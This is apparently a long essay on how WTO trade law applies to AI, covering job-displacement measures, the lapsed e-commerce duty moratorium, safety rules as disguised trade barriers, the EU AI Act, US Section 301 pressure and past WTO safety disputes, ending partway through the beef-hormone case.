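Tsai-fang Chen, a law professor at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University in Taiwan, expects governments to go much further and thinks WTO rules are not ready for it. In *AI, Job Displacement, and the WTO*, Chen (2025) gives the example of a country with a "human-first" rule that requires human agents to handle every customer interaction in its call centres. Agents may use "complementary" AI under their supervision, such as software that suggests replies, but a system that answers customers by itself is illegal. A foreign company that sells such a system persuades its government to complain.

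Legality depends largely on the country's commitments under GATS, the WTO's services treaty. Each member's schedule lists the service sectors it opens to foreign suppliers. In those sectors it owes them national treatment and market access, which rules out quotas and similar limits. The most-favoured-nation obligation applies in unlisted sectors too. A country that never listed call-centre services could therefore ban automated ones, provided it did so for all foreign countries alike. Chen names no country, so the measure in his example could be lawful or unlawful.

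The schedules are also hard to apply to AI. Members wrote them sector by sector, but one AI platform may do work that belongs to transport, finance, law and health care. A chatbot that answers a bank's customers might count as office support or as part of banking. Members also made separate commitments for different ways of supplying a service, including supply across a border (Mode 1) and consumption abroad (Mode 2). When a customer in Lyon chats with a model running in Oregon, lawyers can argue over which mode applies.

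If the country did list call-centre services for cross-border supply, then on Chen's reading its promise to admit foreign services could now cover AI ones, even though everyone assumed at the time that a person would answer. The leading case is *US–Gambling*, which Antigua and Barbuda brought against the American ban on online betting. The United States had listed "other recreational services (except sporting)" without thinking of internet casinos. The panel held that a promise on cross-border supply (Mode 1) covers "all means of delivery, whether by mail, telephone, Internet etc.", unless the schedule specifies otherwise, a principle lawyers call technological neutrality.

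The human-first country can reply that the panel was dealing with the channel through which a service arrives, whereas AI changes who or what performs it. When a human agent speaks to a customer over the internet, a person still performs the service. This reply is weaker than it looks, because software already did the dealer's work in online casinos.

Chen does not develop another risk that *US–Gambling* poses to the human-first country. The WTO's judges treated a complete ban on remote supply as a quota of zero, which breached market access commitments. Those commitments can be breached without discrimination. If a ban on automated call handling also counts as a zero quota, the country loses this point even if it bans its own companies' chatbots as strictly as foreign ones.

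Chen concentrates on the discrimination rules, which require a complainant to show that the services being treated differently are "like" each other. This depends mainly on whether they compete. A translation program and a translator both give the customer a translated text, and the translator may be using the same program. A caller who gets a refund from a chatbot receives much the same service as one who gets it from an agent. Chen thinks there is a strong argument that human and AI services are not alike, but that it will weaken as AI improves. Ministers in the country defending the rule would also weaken its case, because they will have justified the rule by warning that AI is taking call-centre jobs, which amounts to admitting that AI and human agents compete.

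He presents the complaint as a most-favoured-nation claim, in which the foreign company compares its banned system with the "complementary" systems that the rule allows. The company would have to show more than that the two are alike, because the rule favours no country over another if the allowed and banned systems come from the same countries. A national treatment claim looks more promising. In a country whose call-centre agents are local and whose automated systems are all American, the rule would protect a domestic service from a foreign one, even though its wording does not refer to domestic or foreign services.

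If the country has broken one of these obligations, it can try to justify the breach under the general exceptions of GATS, which cover public morals, human health, and the enforcement of laws on fraud, privacy and safety, among other things. They do not mention employment, and Chen finds it unclear whether any of them would justify a response to job losses. Measures are easier to defend on the listed grounds. In *US–Gambling* the judges accepted that a ban on remote betting could be necessary to protect public morals. The United States still lost, because it had not shown that it applied the ban equally to American companies taking bets on horse races.

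A government that wants to protect call-centre jobs therefore has a stronger legal case if it cites privacy or safety. The FCC's reasons, whatever prompted them, fit the GATS exceptions well, whereas saving domestic jobs does not. A government that expected a WTO complaint about an AI rule would tend to write it as a safety rule, even if the pressure for it came from people worried about work. The rule would still have to pass the legal tests for disguised protectionism.

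The country might prefer a safeguard, a temporary restriction that WTO law allows when a surge of imports seriously injures a domestic industry. But the Agreement on Safeguards covers only goods. GATS required members to negotiate an equivalent for services, and they have never agreed on one. Some experts think services need no safeguard, because members can decline to open sensitive sectors or rely on the exceptions. Chen answers that under technological neutrality, sectors that members opened only to people are now open to AI too. He adds that if the exceptions were enough, negotiators would not have ordered talks on a safeguard. This argument is weaker, since they may have ordered talks because they disagreed about whether the exceptions were enough.

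Even the rules for goods fit AI badly. To decide whether an industry has been seriously injured, the authorities must look at imports, market share, sales, production, productivity, capacity utilisation, profits and employment together. Suppose those rules covered a country's call-centre companies, and the companies rented a foreign AI system, cut their staff from 10,000 to 3,000, answered more calls and doubled their profits. The industry would probably not count as seriously injured, because the signs other than employment are good. The companies would also be unlikely to complain, because they chose the system. Each safeguard applies to a particular product, so a country facing job losses across the economy would need dozens of them.

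### Duties on AI services

A tariff on foreign AI services was hardly an option when Chen wrote. In 1998 WTO members promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, and they regularly renewed this moratorium (International Institute for Sustainable Development, *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*, 2026). It expired on 30 March 2026, when a ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, ended without agreement (World Economic Forum, *MC14 in Yaoundé*, 2026).

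Governments had disagreed about how long to extend the moratorium on e-commerce tariffs (Bloomberg Law's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026)). The United States, supported by the EU and Japan, wanted a long or permanent extension, while India and other developing countries opposed one, as The Wire's *WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference Ends in Deadlock* reports. According to the USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), 164 members accepted an extension to the end of 2030, but Brazil and Turkey blocked it. Two members could do so because the WTO decides by consensus. Chen records developing countries' long-standing complaint that the moratorium reduces their revenue and limits their freedom to make policy, which has little to do with AI displacement.

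A two-day meeting in Geneva of the General Council, which runs the WTO between ministerial conferences, has since ended with no decision on the moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. A smaller group is going ahead with a separate agreement on electronic commerce that bans these duties among its members (Digital Watch's *WTO Ministerial*). The agreement has 67 members, and in July the United States, Brazil, India and Pakistan questioned its status in the WTO, while Singapore and China defended it, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026).

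The lapse of the moratorium allows fewer duties than it seems to. Many free trade agreements still ban duties on electronic transmissions between their parties. If a country has listed a service sector in its GATS schedule, a charge in that sector that only foreign suppliers pay also breaches national treatment, with or without a moratorium. The human-first country could most safely put a duty on foreign chatbots if it had never listed call-centre services, and in that case it could also have banned the chatbots.

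Pressure from Washington may matter more than either. In June 2025, Canada dropped a tax on the revenue of large digital companies, most of them American, two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. That tax also applied to large Canadian companies. A duty on foreign AI alone would be a more obvious target for US pressure.

A duty would be among the kinds of protectionism least harmful to AI safety, because it would raise the price of a foreign model without changing what the developer must test or whose results a regulator accepts. A government that can tax foreign AI has less reason to keep it out by requiring a special certificate, although it could do both. That is a reason to regret the lapse somewhat less than trade officials do.

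### What Chen would change

Chen wants WTO law to separate AI that replaces workers from AI that helps them. Under his proposal, members would issue an official interpretation that the two are not "like" products or services, so a country could restrict one and admit the other. They would also reconsider technological neutrality and the moratorium, which was still in force when he wrote. Measures that protect workers from machines would count as protecting public morals, which would fill the gap in the exceptions.

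His most ambitious proposal is a special AI safeguard that would cover goods, services and combinations of the two, and could apply across several sectors at once. A government would not have to show that the imports resulted from unforeseen developments, as current rules require for goods. Actual or potential job loss would be enough to prove injury, even if the industry's output and profits were rising. Developing countries would not have to compensate the exporters they shut out.

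He would let members subsidise retraining, or AI that helps workers, without risk of a complaint, and would put new limits on subsidies that speed up automation. An "AI Adjustment Fund" would help poorer members pay for training and social safety nets.

### Whether looser rules would contain protectionism or license it

Chen bases his case for these changes partly on a prediction that governments facing concentrated job losses will restrict AI imports whatever the treaties allow. If the WTO leaves them no lawful way to do it, he argues, they will act alone or in bilateral deals, outside any common rules. He thinks it would be better to permit the measures in advance, subject to openness, a time limit and a threshold of job losses.

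Chen's argument has some historical support. In the 1980s governments found the old safeguard rule too demanding and went around it. The best-known example is Japan's "voluntary" limit on car exports to the United States, adopted under American pressure. Members accepted a similar argument in the 1995 Agreement on Safeguards, which banned such arrangements and in exchange made lawful safeguards easier to use, notably by suspending exporters' right to retaliate for up to three years in many cases.

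The aftermath of *US–Gambling* supports the other side. The United States lost the case but kept its ban without leaving the system. It used a GATS procedure for withdrawing a commitment, and in 2007 it agreed on compensation with the EU, Japan and Canada. A country that regrets having opened its call-centre market could do the same. The route is slow, and Chen is right that it is expensive for small economies. But Antigua, the small country that had won the case, got very little from its victory, which suggests that trade law already constrains large members less. It has constrained them even less since December 2019, when the WTO's Appellate Body lost the quorum it needs to hear cases. A government that loses before a panel can now stall the ruling by appealing. The rules therefore seem less likely to push a powerful government out of the system than their rigidity on paper suggests.

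The objection that Chen's reforms would license protectionism is most convincing against the safeguard. He cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI affects, or could affect, nearly 40 per cent of jobs worldwide and about 60 per cent in advanced economies. If *potential* job loss proves injury, almost every government could meet the test today in almost any sector. A time limit would help only if governments could not renew the measure on the same evidence, which would remain available for years. Requiring measured job losses would solve much of this problem, but Chen points out that few employers disclose whether AI caused a layoff or hiring freeze.

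If a safeguard restricts foreign chatbots but not domestic ones, call centres can buy the domestic product and dismiss the same people, so the local software company benefits instead of the workers. Chen says he wants to protect workers from machines, not industries from trade, but one of his own examples blurs that distinction. In it, a government subsidises call centres on condition that they use locally developed AI and retrain some of their staff. He defends the condition by arguing that the subsidy might otherwise fail to preserve jobs. The retraining requirement could preserve jobs, but it is hard to see why the software has to be local, since a foreign tool can help an agent just as well.

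A narrower reform would excuse a restriction only if it applied equally to domestic AI. This would allow the human-first rule but not a safeguard against foreign AI alone. An employment exception limited in this way would still address the main threat to even-handed rules under present law, which is the zero-quota reading of market access. It might also make governments less likely to present job protection as safety or privacy, since they could lawfully say they were protecting call-centre workers without inventing a danger in the foreign product. But they might still cite safety because it is easier to justify to voters and trading partners.

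Either version needs someone to decide which AI counts as complementary, and that depends on how the model is used. The same model can answer customers by itself in one company and draft replies for an agent in another. Chen admits that the distinction will sometimes be unworkable. Officials would have to inspect how each buyer uses a system, or require a certificate from the supplier, and they would be judging its effect on employment, for which no international test exists. If each country wrote its own test, software certified in Canada as helping workers could be banned in the Philippines for replacing them.

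## How a safety rule can work as a trade barrier

A government can write the same safety rule for every company and still favour domestic ones. Suppose a country requires tests for software that gives patients medical advice. The danger is real, because a patient can die if a chatbot misses the signs of a stroke. The effect on trade depends on how the country arranges the testing.

A country might accept safety test results only from laboratories in its own territory. This is reasonable in one respect, because officials can inspect a local laboratory and prosecute one that cheats. But a developer in Toronto that has already tested its model would have to send it abroad to be tested again, translate the paperwork and wait behind local companies that know the laboratory's staff.

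The country might also require foreign companies to appoint a local representative whom the regulator can question or take to court. But domestic companies do not need a representative, and the cost is about the same for a foreign company of ten people as for a very large one.

Tests can also fit domestic products better than foreign ones. If the country's developers all sell software that runs on a hospital's own computers, officials may write a test that involves inspecting those computers. A model that runs in a distant data centre will then fail, however good its advice. This can happen unintentionally, because officials write tests for the products they know and consult local engineers.

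Slow approval does the most harm where products become outdated quickly. If a new model stays competitive for twelve months and approval takes four, the developer loses a third of the time it has to sell the model. Many rules also exempt products that were on sale before the rules took effect, so an older domestic product may keep its customers while a newer foreign one waits for approval.

### Why small foreign companies leave first

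A supplier enters a market only if its total margin on sales there exceeds the fixed cost of certification. In an invented example, four countries each require a €400,000-a-year certificate for hiring software, and every supplier earns a margin of €100 per licence. A supplier selling in all four countries needs only one certificate under mutual recognition, but if the four regimes are incompatible it needs four, at a total cost of €1.6 million a year.

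| Supplier | Licences sold at home | Licences sold in each of three foreign markets | Profit under mutual recognition | Profit under four regimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 200,000 | 50,000 | €34.6 million | €33.4 million |
| Medium | 10,000 | 5,000 | €2.1 million | €0.9 million |
| Small | 5,000 | 1,500 | €550,000 | €100,000 (home sales only) |

A separate certificate pays for itself only if the supplier sells more than 4,000 licences in the market that requires it (€400,000 ÷ €100). The small company earns €150,000 in each foreign market, so it leaves all three. The medium company stays but loses 57 per cent of its profit. The large one loses about 3.5 per cent, which may matter little to it.

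The small company may still prefer the separate regimes. Suppose each country has one small supplier like it. When the regimes split, three small foreign rivals leave its home market, abandoning 4,500 customers, as many as it has lost abroad. If it wins them all, its profit returns to €550,000. If it then raises its price by €10 and keeps its customers, it earns €645,000, more than under mutual recognition. In practice the large company would take some of those customers, but a supplier that hardly exports loses few foreign sales and faces less foreign competition at home.

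Real exporters behave much like the ones in the example. In *Product standards and margins of trade* (2015), Lionel Fontagné, Gianluca Orefice and colleagues studied French companies facing foreign food, plant and animal health rules that had drawn complaints at the WTO. The rules drove some companies out of those markets and reduced the sales of others, but hurt large exporters less.

A second test can add some safety. If two independent laboratories each miss a dangerous fault one time in ten, both will miss it one time in a hundred. But when regulators reject each other's certificates and don't share their findings, companies have to pay for both tests, and each country is protected only by its own.

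### Why companies and campaigners ask for such rules

A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described this commercial motive in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A tariff also raises foreign competitors' costs, but trade agreements cap tariffs, and voters can see them. A testing requirement is harder to recognize as a trade barrier. It is also more wasteful, because a tariff brings the government revenue, while the money spent on a duplicate test pays for work already done.

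The people who lose from such a rule rarely organise against it. Customers pay slightly more for software without knowing why, and foreign suppliers cannot vote. The domestic producers who gain are few and know what the rule is worth to them.

Protectionists seldom have to campaign alone for a safety rule. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the American economist Bruce Yandle named this type of alliance after two groups that supported American bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited by selling illegal drink while the shops could not. A law requiring local tests of foreign AI could similarly bring together safety campaigners, domestic developers and unions whose members fear for their jobs. The campaigners would be sincere, which would help the other groups, so an observer could not judge the rule by who supports it.

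Ronald Fischer and Pablo Serra's *Standards and protection* (2000) offers a better test, which counts a standard as protectionist when it differs from the one the government would choose if all the producers were domestic. For medical chatbots, the question is whether the health ministry would still insist on inspecting the hospital's computers if local companies ran their models in distant data centres. Nobody can observe the answer directly, but trade law has conditions that test for something similar.

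### What the TBT Agreement requires

Under the TBT Agreement, governments may restrict trade for human health, safety, the environment, national security and other legitimate aims if they meet several conditions.

Using the same wording for domestic and foreign medical chatbots would not be enough to satisfy the ban on discrimination. WTO judges have held in several disputes that a rule can discriminate if it puts foreign products at a disadvantage that its legitimate aim does not explain. The inspection of hospital computers could be discriminatory for this reason if most of the providers that host their chatbots remotely are foreign.

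The rule must not restrict trade more than its aim requires, given the harm that would result if the aim were not met. A complainant normally has to propose a less restrictive measure that would protect patients equally well, such as putting test questions to the chatbot over the internet, because the country does not have to accept more strokes to increase trade. Where appropriate, the rule should also set requirements for a product's performance rather than its design.

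If a relevant international standard exists, a country must use it as a basis for its safety rule, unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the rule's purpose. A safety rule that follows an international standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

Officials must accept equivalent foreign test results whenever possible and process applications as quickly as they can, without putting foreign products behind domestic ones. They may not put test facilities where they cause applicants unnecessary inconvenience. If a manufacturer changes a product after certification, officials may retest it only as much as they need to be confident that it still complies.

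### Why AI fits these conditions badly

The boundary between the TBT Agreement and GATS is unsettled, which affects how freely a government can refuse foreign test results. An AI model inside a hospital scanner is part of a product, but GATS may govern the same model on a website, or a copy that a hospital downloads and runs itself. GATS allows governments to recognise foreign certificates but does not oblige them to accept equivalent foreign test results. A government could therefore keep more freedom to refuse foreign tests by regulating access to a model instead of the software that contains it.

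Governments bring AI rules to the committee that oversees the TBT Agreement. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024) treats these notifications as a reason to study how the treaty could be used for AI, but lists whether AI fits the treaty at all as an open problem. The EU notified the committee of its draft AI Act in 2021, which does not settle the legal question but would make it awkward for the EU to argue that the treaty is irrelevant to AI.

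Another problem she lists is that AI is autonomous and adaptable, which makes certificates go out of date. A car model changes little between tests, but AI developers may release several versions a year, and customers connect them to new tools or retrain them on their own data. A small update can change a model's behaviour in ways that nobody thought to check, so a regulator can plausibly insist on a full retest, and the rule about limited retesting then does little to limit what it can demand.

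Frequent retesting also multiplies the cost of separate regimes. If the invented suppliers had to certify each of three versions a year, a supplier selling in all four countries would need twelve certificates, compared with three under mutual recognition. The medium company would spend €1.2 million on certificates in each market and earn at most €1 million there, so it would stop selling everywhere, even at home. Under mutual recognition, it would still make €1.3 million.

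By da Fonseca Azevedo's count in August 2024, the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI had published 31 standards and was developing 36 more, while the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, had published over 100. Most international AI standards deal with vocabulary, methods or management, and few set a level of safety. A government that wants to limit how much help a model may give with a cyberattack will find no agreed threshold to adopt.

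The AI institutes' joint guidance on evaluation probably doesn't count as an international standard either. The TBT Agreement defines an international body as one open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members, and the institutes' network is far smaller. So a government could ignore the most relevant advice on testing advanced AI without breaking its duty to use international standards.

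### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The EU AI Act is the main real case of an AI safety law that foreign companies call a trade barrier. It applies to any provider whose systems or models reach the EU market. The postponement of its high-risk rules leaves this timetable:

| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
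| August 2026 | The Commission can fine those providers |
| December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, education and policing |
| August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI inside products that EU safety law already covers |

Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of their training data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. They will also have to show adequate accuracy and cybersecurity. Most will assess their own systems, attach the CE mark that shows conformity with EU law, and register the system in an EU database. An independent testing body will assess the others, such as certain biometric systems and AI inside products that already need outside inspection.

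The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of such models must also evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must reduce the risks they find, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents.

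The Act creates a small trade barrier by requiring providers outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative inside it, with an exception for some openly published models. It also offers a route to mutual recognition, since the EU may authorise foreign bodies to certify high-risk systems if their country has concluded an agreement with it. The Act sensibly requires no new assessment for changes that occur as a system keeps learning, if the provider described them in advance and the initial assessment covered them.

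### The charge against the Act

*The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues that the Act burdens American companies disproportionately. Most of Nagrath's case rests on market shares. American-built chatbots receive more than 95 per cent of European chatbot traffic. Of the 12 developers whose models have probably crossed the 10²⁵ threshold, seven are American and one is European. She also cites Palantir's police software in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands as an example of American dominance in high-risk systems.

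She also objects to the fines, because the Act caps them as a share of a company's worldwide revenue from all its businesses. Microsoft had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 fiscal year and projected annual AI revenue of $13 billion, less than 5 per cent of the total. The highest cap, 7 per cent, applies only to banned practices and would come to $19.7 billion, more than the projected AI revenue. The cap for breaches of the rules on general-purpose models is 3 per cent, or about $8.5 billion, nearly two-thirds of the AI revenue.

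She says Chinese developers escape a comparable burden because they sell so little in Europe, where their chatbots have 0.03 per cent of the market. They can spend the money they save on research and on expansion in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia.

These figures show who will pay most of the costs, but not that the rules discriminate. American companies pay more in total because they sell more. A Chinese or French company with the same products and sales would have the same duties, except that the French one would not have to appoint a representative. The fine formula penalises diversified companies of any nationality, so it would expose Siemens in the same way as Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic, which earn nearly all their money from AI, have little reason to complain about it. The high-risk requirements, which produce much of the burden in Nagrath's argument, did not apply to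 anyone when she wrote in September 2026.

Her complaint would be strongest if it were about where lawmakers drew the lines. American officials made that argument about another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, which regulates competition on the largest online platforms. They told EU ministers that its thresholds often catch almost only American companies (Eunews, 2025). A threshold of 10²⁵ operations could be suspect in the same way if it sat just above the size of European models, but it catches a European developer. Training compute is also connected with danger, since models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. It is a crude measure, but a government with no domestic industry to protect might still have chosen it.

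Under the TBT Agreement, the most promising complaint would be that the EU did not use an international standard. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 does not give a company the EU AI Act's presumption of conformity, and Europe's standards bodies wrote EN 18286 instead. The EU can reply that the international standard deals mainly with how an organisation handles its own risks, while the Act protects the health, safety and rights of other people, so the standard is inappropriate for the Act's purpose. That is a reasonable argument, though a company may still end up paying for both audits. A complaint about refused foreign tests would be weaker, because most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves and developers of general-purpose models can run their own evaluations anywhere.

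### The European reply

European officials have mostly defended their digital laws as a group. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, called them "democratically adopted" and promised to protect Europe's "tech sovereignty", according to Bloomberg's *EU Pushes Back Against US Effort to Change Bloc’s Tech Rules* (2025). Stanciuc (2026), in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, reports that the Commission also denies that its laws on online platforms single out American companies.

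The European Parliament's *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy* (2026), a non-binding resolution of 20 May, comes closer to answering the charge about AI. Parliament warned that diverging compliance regimes could fragment markets and raise the cost of trade. It asked the Commission to use international standards and WTO rules on technical barriers to keep divergence from becoming an "unjustified trade barrier". It also conceded that premature or excessive regulation could damage innovation.

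The resolution is less conciliatory about whose rules others should converge on. Parliament wants the EU to promote the AI Act as an international benchmark, with a global minimum of protection against the most serious risks. A coalition of "like-minded partners" would go further and faster. The coalition could restore mutual recognition among its members but would leave everyone else worse off by comparison. The economist Richard Baldwin warned of this effect from rich countries' recognition agreements in *Regulatory Protectionism, Developing Nations, and a Two-Tier World Trade System* (2000). A developer in Nairobi could meet the same safety requirements as one in Tokyo and still have to pay for a second certificate.

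In another passage, Parliament asks the Commission to give EU-based providers priority in public purchasing of critical cloud and AI services, while keeping access open to like-minded foreign providers that meet EU certification requirements. Foreign bidders would then face both a certification test and a preference based on nationality, and one that lost a contract could find it hard to tell which was the reason.

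In the resolution, members also warned of job losses from automation and from trade in AI-enabled services. They called for strategies to prepare workers and for studies of the effects in trade negotiations, but did not propose to restrict foreign AI in response. The AI Act shows how a safety law becomes a trade dispute, but it is not evidence that job losses produced the law, because it became law in 2024, before AI had much visible effect on office employment.

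### The American trade investigation of July 2026

The United States has a faster way to retaliate than a WTO complaint. Under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, the US Trade Representative (USTR) may impose tariffs if it finds that a foreign practice is unreasonable or discriminatory and burdens American commerce. The practice does not have to break a trade agreement. USTR must publish a notice, take comments and hold a hearing if anyone asks for one, according to the law firm Covington's briefing *Current and Forthcoming Section 301 Trade Actions by the Trump Administration* (2026). In a 2026 case about goods made with forced labour, USTR still reached its finding 82 days after opening the investigation.

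On 23 July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act for favouring its own services in search results and restricting how app developers could tell users about cheaper offers elsewhere. The next day President Trump announced that the United States would immediately begin a Section 301 investigation into EU fines on American technology companies. He wrote that the country was "not a 'PIGGYBANK' for Europe" and predicted a substantial tariff (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). He also claimed that the EU had imposed its fines without explanation, which Hallam (2026) called false in *Trump threatens EU with tariff probe over Google, tech fines*.

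The pressure for the investigation had centred on competition and content rules. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), published in June, was about the Digital Markets Act. The July letter from 25 members of the House named that law and the Digital Services Act, which governs online content, according to ITIF's *Trump Admin Is Right to Use Section 301* (2026). Jamieson Greer, the Trade Representative, criticised the Google fine and the Digital Markets Act in USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026). Neither his statement nor Trump's announcement, as the two news reports give it, mentioned the AI Act.

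In August Covington still described the promised investigation as something USTR might open, and it does not seem to have formally begun by early December. Washington kept up the pressure in other ways, particularly through the 50 per cent tariff it has charged on European steel and aluminium since June 2025. In October Penfrat (2026), a digital-rights campaigner, quoted a Politico report that the United States would not lower steel tariffs unless the EU softened its enforcement of the Digital Markets Act.

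A separate Section 301 case did reach the EU in November. USTR (2026) found that 14 economies had burdened American commerce through excess manufacturing capacity. It proposed a 15 per cent tariff on EU goods and will take comments until 5 January 2027, according to Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026). Because the case concerns manufacturing, the tariff would not penalise the EU for its technology rules.

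Yan Guangpu, a trade specialist interviewed in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* (冯, 2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, expects the costs of such a case to fall on European exporters with no connection to technology. That makes the threat effective, because a steelmaker in Linz has no interest in how Google ranks hotels but has every reason to ask its government why European steel should face tariffs over it. The Commission could face the same pressure over AI safety, because it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026 and the largest providers are American. Fear of a tariff could then affect whether the Commission enforces the duty to test their models.

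### When "trade barrier" is an argument against safety

Some Europeans think that fear has already had an effect. Eunews wrote that the Commission's November 2025 package to simplify the AI Act and data protection law already favoured American multinationals. Days after the Commission presented it, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, offered a steel and aluminium deal in exchange for weaker technology rules. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, answered that the rulebook was "not up for negotiation", according to Bloomberg's *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025). Euronews (2026) reported that by April 2026 the EU was stressing cooperation with Washington more than fines. In its resolution the following month, the Parliament warned that outside interference could dilute European standards.

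The timing makes American influence on the AI Act plausible but doesn't prove it. The late technical standards are enough to explain the delay, and European companies wanted it too. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Their letter also counts against the idea that the Act exists to protect European industry, since the companies it would supposedly protect were asking for relief from it. Businesses and the US government have also both pushed to loosen other EU laws. The EU narrowed its human rights and environmental rules for supply chains after companies complained, and the US government then objected that it had not gone far enough, according to Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026).

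Economic theory gives a reason to take the counter-charge seriously. In *The Political Economy of International Regulatory Cooperation* (2023), Giovanni Maggi and Ralph Ossa modelled governments that negotiate common rules while producers lobby them. When the rules concern the product itself, producers in different countries all tend to want looser ones. If their lobbies are strong enough, an international agreement on such rules leaves people worse off than separate national rules would. Agreements on production methods tend to tighten the rules instead, because each country's producers want their foreign competitors to face strict ones. Most AI safety requirements concern the product, so removing every difference between countries could mean settling on rules that suit the AI companies in all of them.

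Safety arguments can be misused in the same way. Google's head of global affairs, Kent Walker, complained that the Digital Markets Act forces the company to "dismantle safety protections" in its app store, and Greer said the Commission's measures against Google endangered users' privacy and security. They may be partly right, since an app store with fewer controls could let in more fraud. But Google also earns commission on the payments it wants to keep inside its store, just as a domestic laboratory earns fees from the foreign products it insists on retesting.

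A company's proposed change to a rule is more informative than the label it uses. A developer that asks the Commission to accept a British AISI evaluation of its model's hacking ability wants to avoid paying for the same evidence twice, whereas one that asks the Commission to drop the evaluation wants Europeans to have less evidence. Nagrath recommends that the EU simplify its rules and cooperate more closely with Washington. Cooperation could mean accepting each other's tests, which would lower American companies' costs without lowering the level of protection. Simplification could mean almost anything, including dropping tests.

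## What past trade disputes over safety rules led to

A government that thinks a foreign safety rule is a disguised trade barrier can complain to the WTO. A panel of three trade specialists hears the case. Until December 2019, either side could appeal the panel's ruling to the Appellate Body, a standing group of seven judges. A government that loses has to change its rule. If it does not, the WTO can let the winner retaliate with extra tariffs, up to a value that arbitrators set.

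Four of these cases concern beef, genetically modified crops, cigarettes and tuna. The complainants won the first main ruling in all four, but the losing governments kept most of what they were defending.

| Rule | Complaint | Main ruling | Retaliation the WTO allowed, per year | Outcome for the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on hormone-treated beef | US and Canada, 1996 | Against the EU, 1998 | US$116.8 million (US) and C$11.3 million (Canada) | The EU kept the ban |
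| EU approvals of modified crops | US, Canada and Argentina, 2003 | Against the EU, 2006 | None | Approvals resumed, but member states still deadlock over them |
| US ban on clove cigarettes | Indonesia, 2010 | Against the US, 2012 | None (Indonesia asked for $42.9 million) | The US kept the ban, and menthol stayed on sale |
| US "dolphin-safe" tuna label | Mexico, 2008 | Against the US, 2012; for the US, 2018 | $163.2 million | The US kept the label and tightened it for other fishing fleets |

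### Hormone-treated beef

American ranchers implant hormones in cattle so they grow faster on less feed. About 90 per cent of cattle on US feedlots are treated, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute*. The EU began restricting hormones in farming in 1981, and from January 1989 it refused meat from treated animals.

Consumers and farmers both wanted the ban on hormone-treated beef. In the 1970s some French veal producers illegally used a synthetic hormone called DES, and many Europeans connected it with reports of hormonal problems among Italian adolescents. Many cattle farmers feared cheaper American beef. The EU was paying to store large beef surpluses, and its agricultural officials resisted anything that might shrink farming and add to unemployment. Of the four rules, this one comes closest to a safety measure that governments kept partly to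 save jobs. But the ban also denied European farmers a technology that would have cut their costs. Nobody can say how much each motive counted.

The case fell under the SPS Agreement, the WTO treaty on food safety and animal and plant health. It lets a country go beyond an international standard only if a scientific risk assessment supports the stricter rule. In 1995 the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the United Nations food-standards body, had voted 33 to 29 to adopt standards for five of the six hormones in dispute. It set residue limits for two synthetic hormones and considered limits unnecessary for the three natural ones.

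*EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998), a report by the WTO's Appellate Body, rejected the EU's ban on hormone-treated beef but gave governments more freedom than that result suggests. A government may aim for no added risk at all, and it may rely on a minority of scientists if they are qualified and respected. But it has to assess the particular risk it is regulating. Most of the EU's studies examined whether hormones can cause cancer, and few dealt with residues in treated beef. One expert told the panel that of a million women, about 110,000 would get breast cancer, one of them from eating treated meat. The judges thought this estimate, which was not based on his own research on residues, was too little to support a ban.

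The EU responded by commissioning 17 studies and keeping its hormone ban. It missed its May 1999 deadline, and in July the United States put 100 per cent duties on Roquefort cheese, truffles, Dijon mustard and other foods. British goods escaped because Britain supported lifting the ban. In 2003 the EU announced that one of the six hormones, estradiol-17β, causes cancer. It banned that hormone permanently and the other five provisionally, under a clause for cases where the evidence is insufficient. In 2008 the Appellate Body struck down neither the ban nor the sanctions, according to *Hormone Ban in Dispute Again*, from the American Society of International Law.

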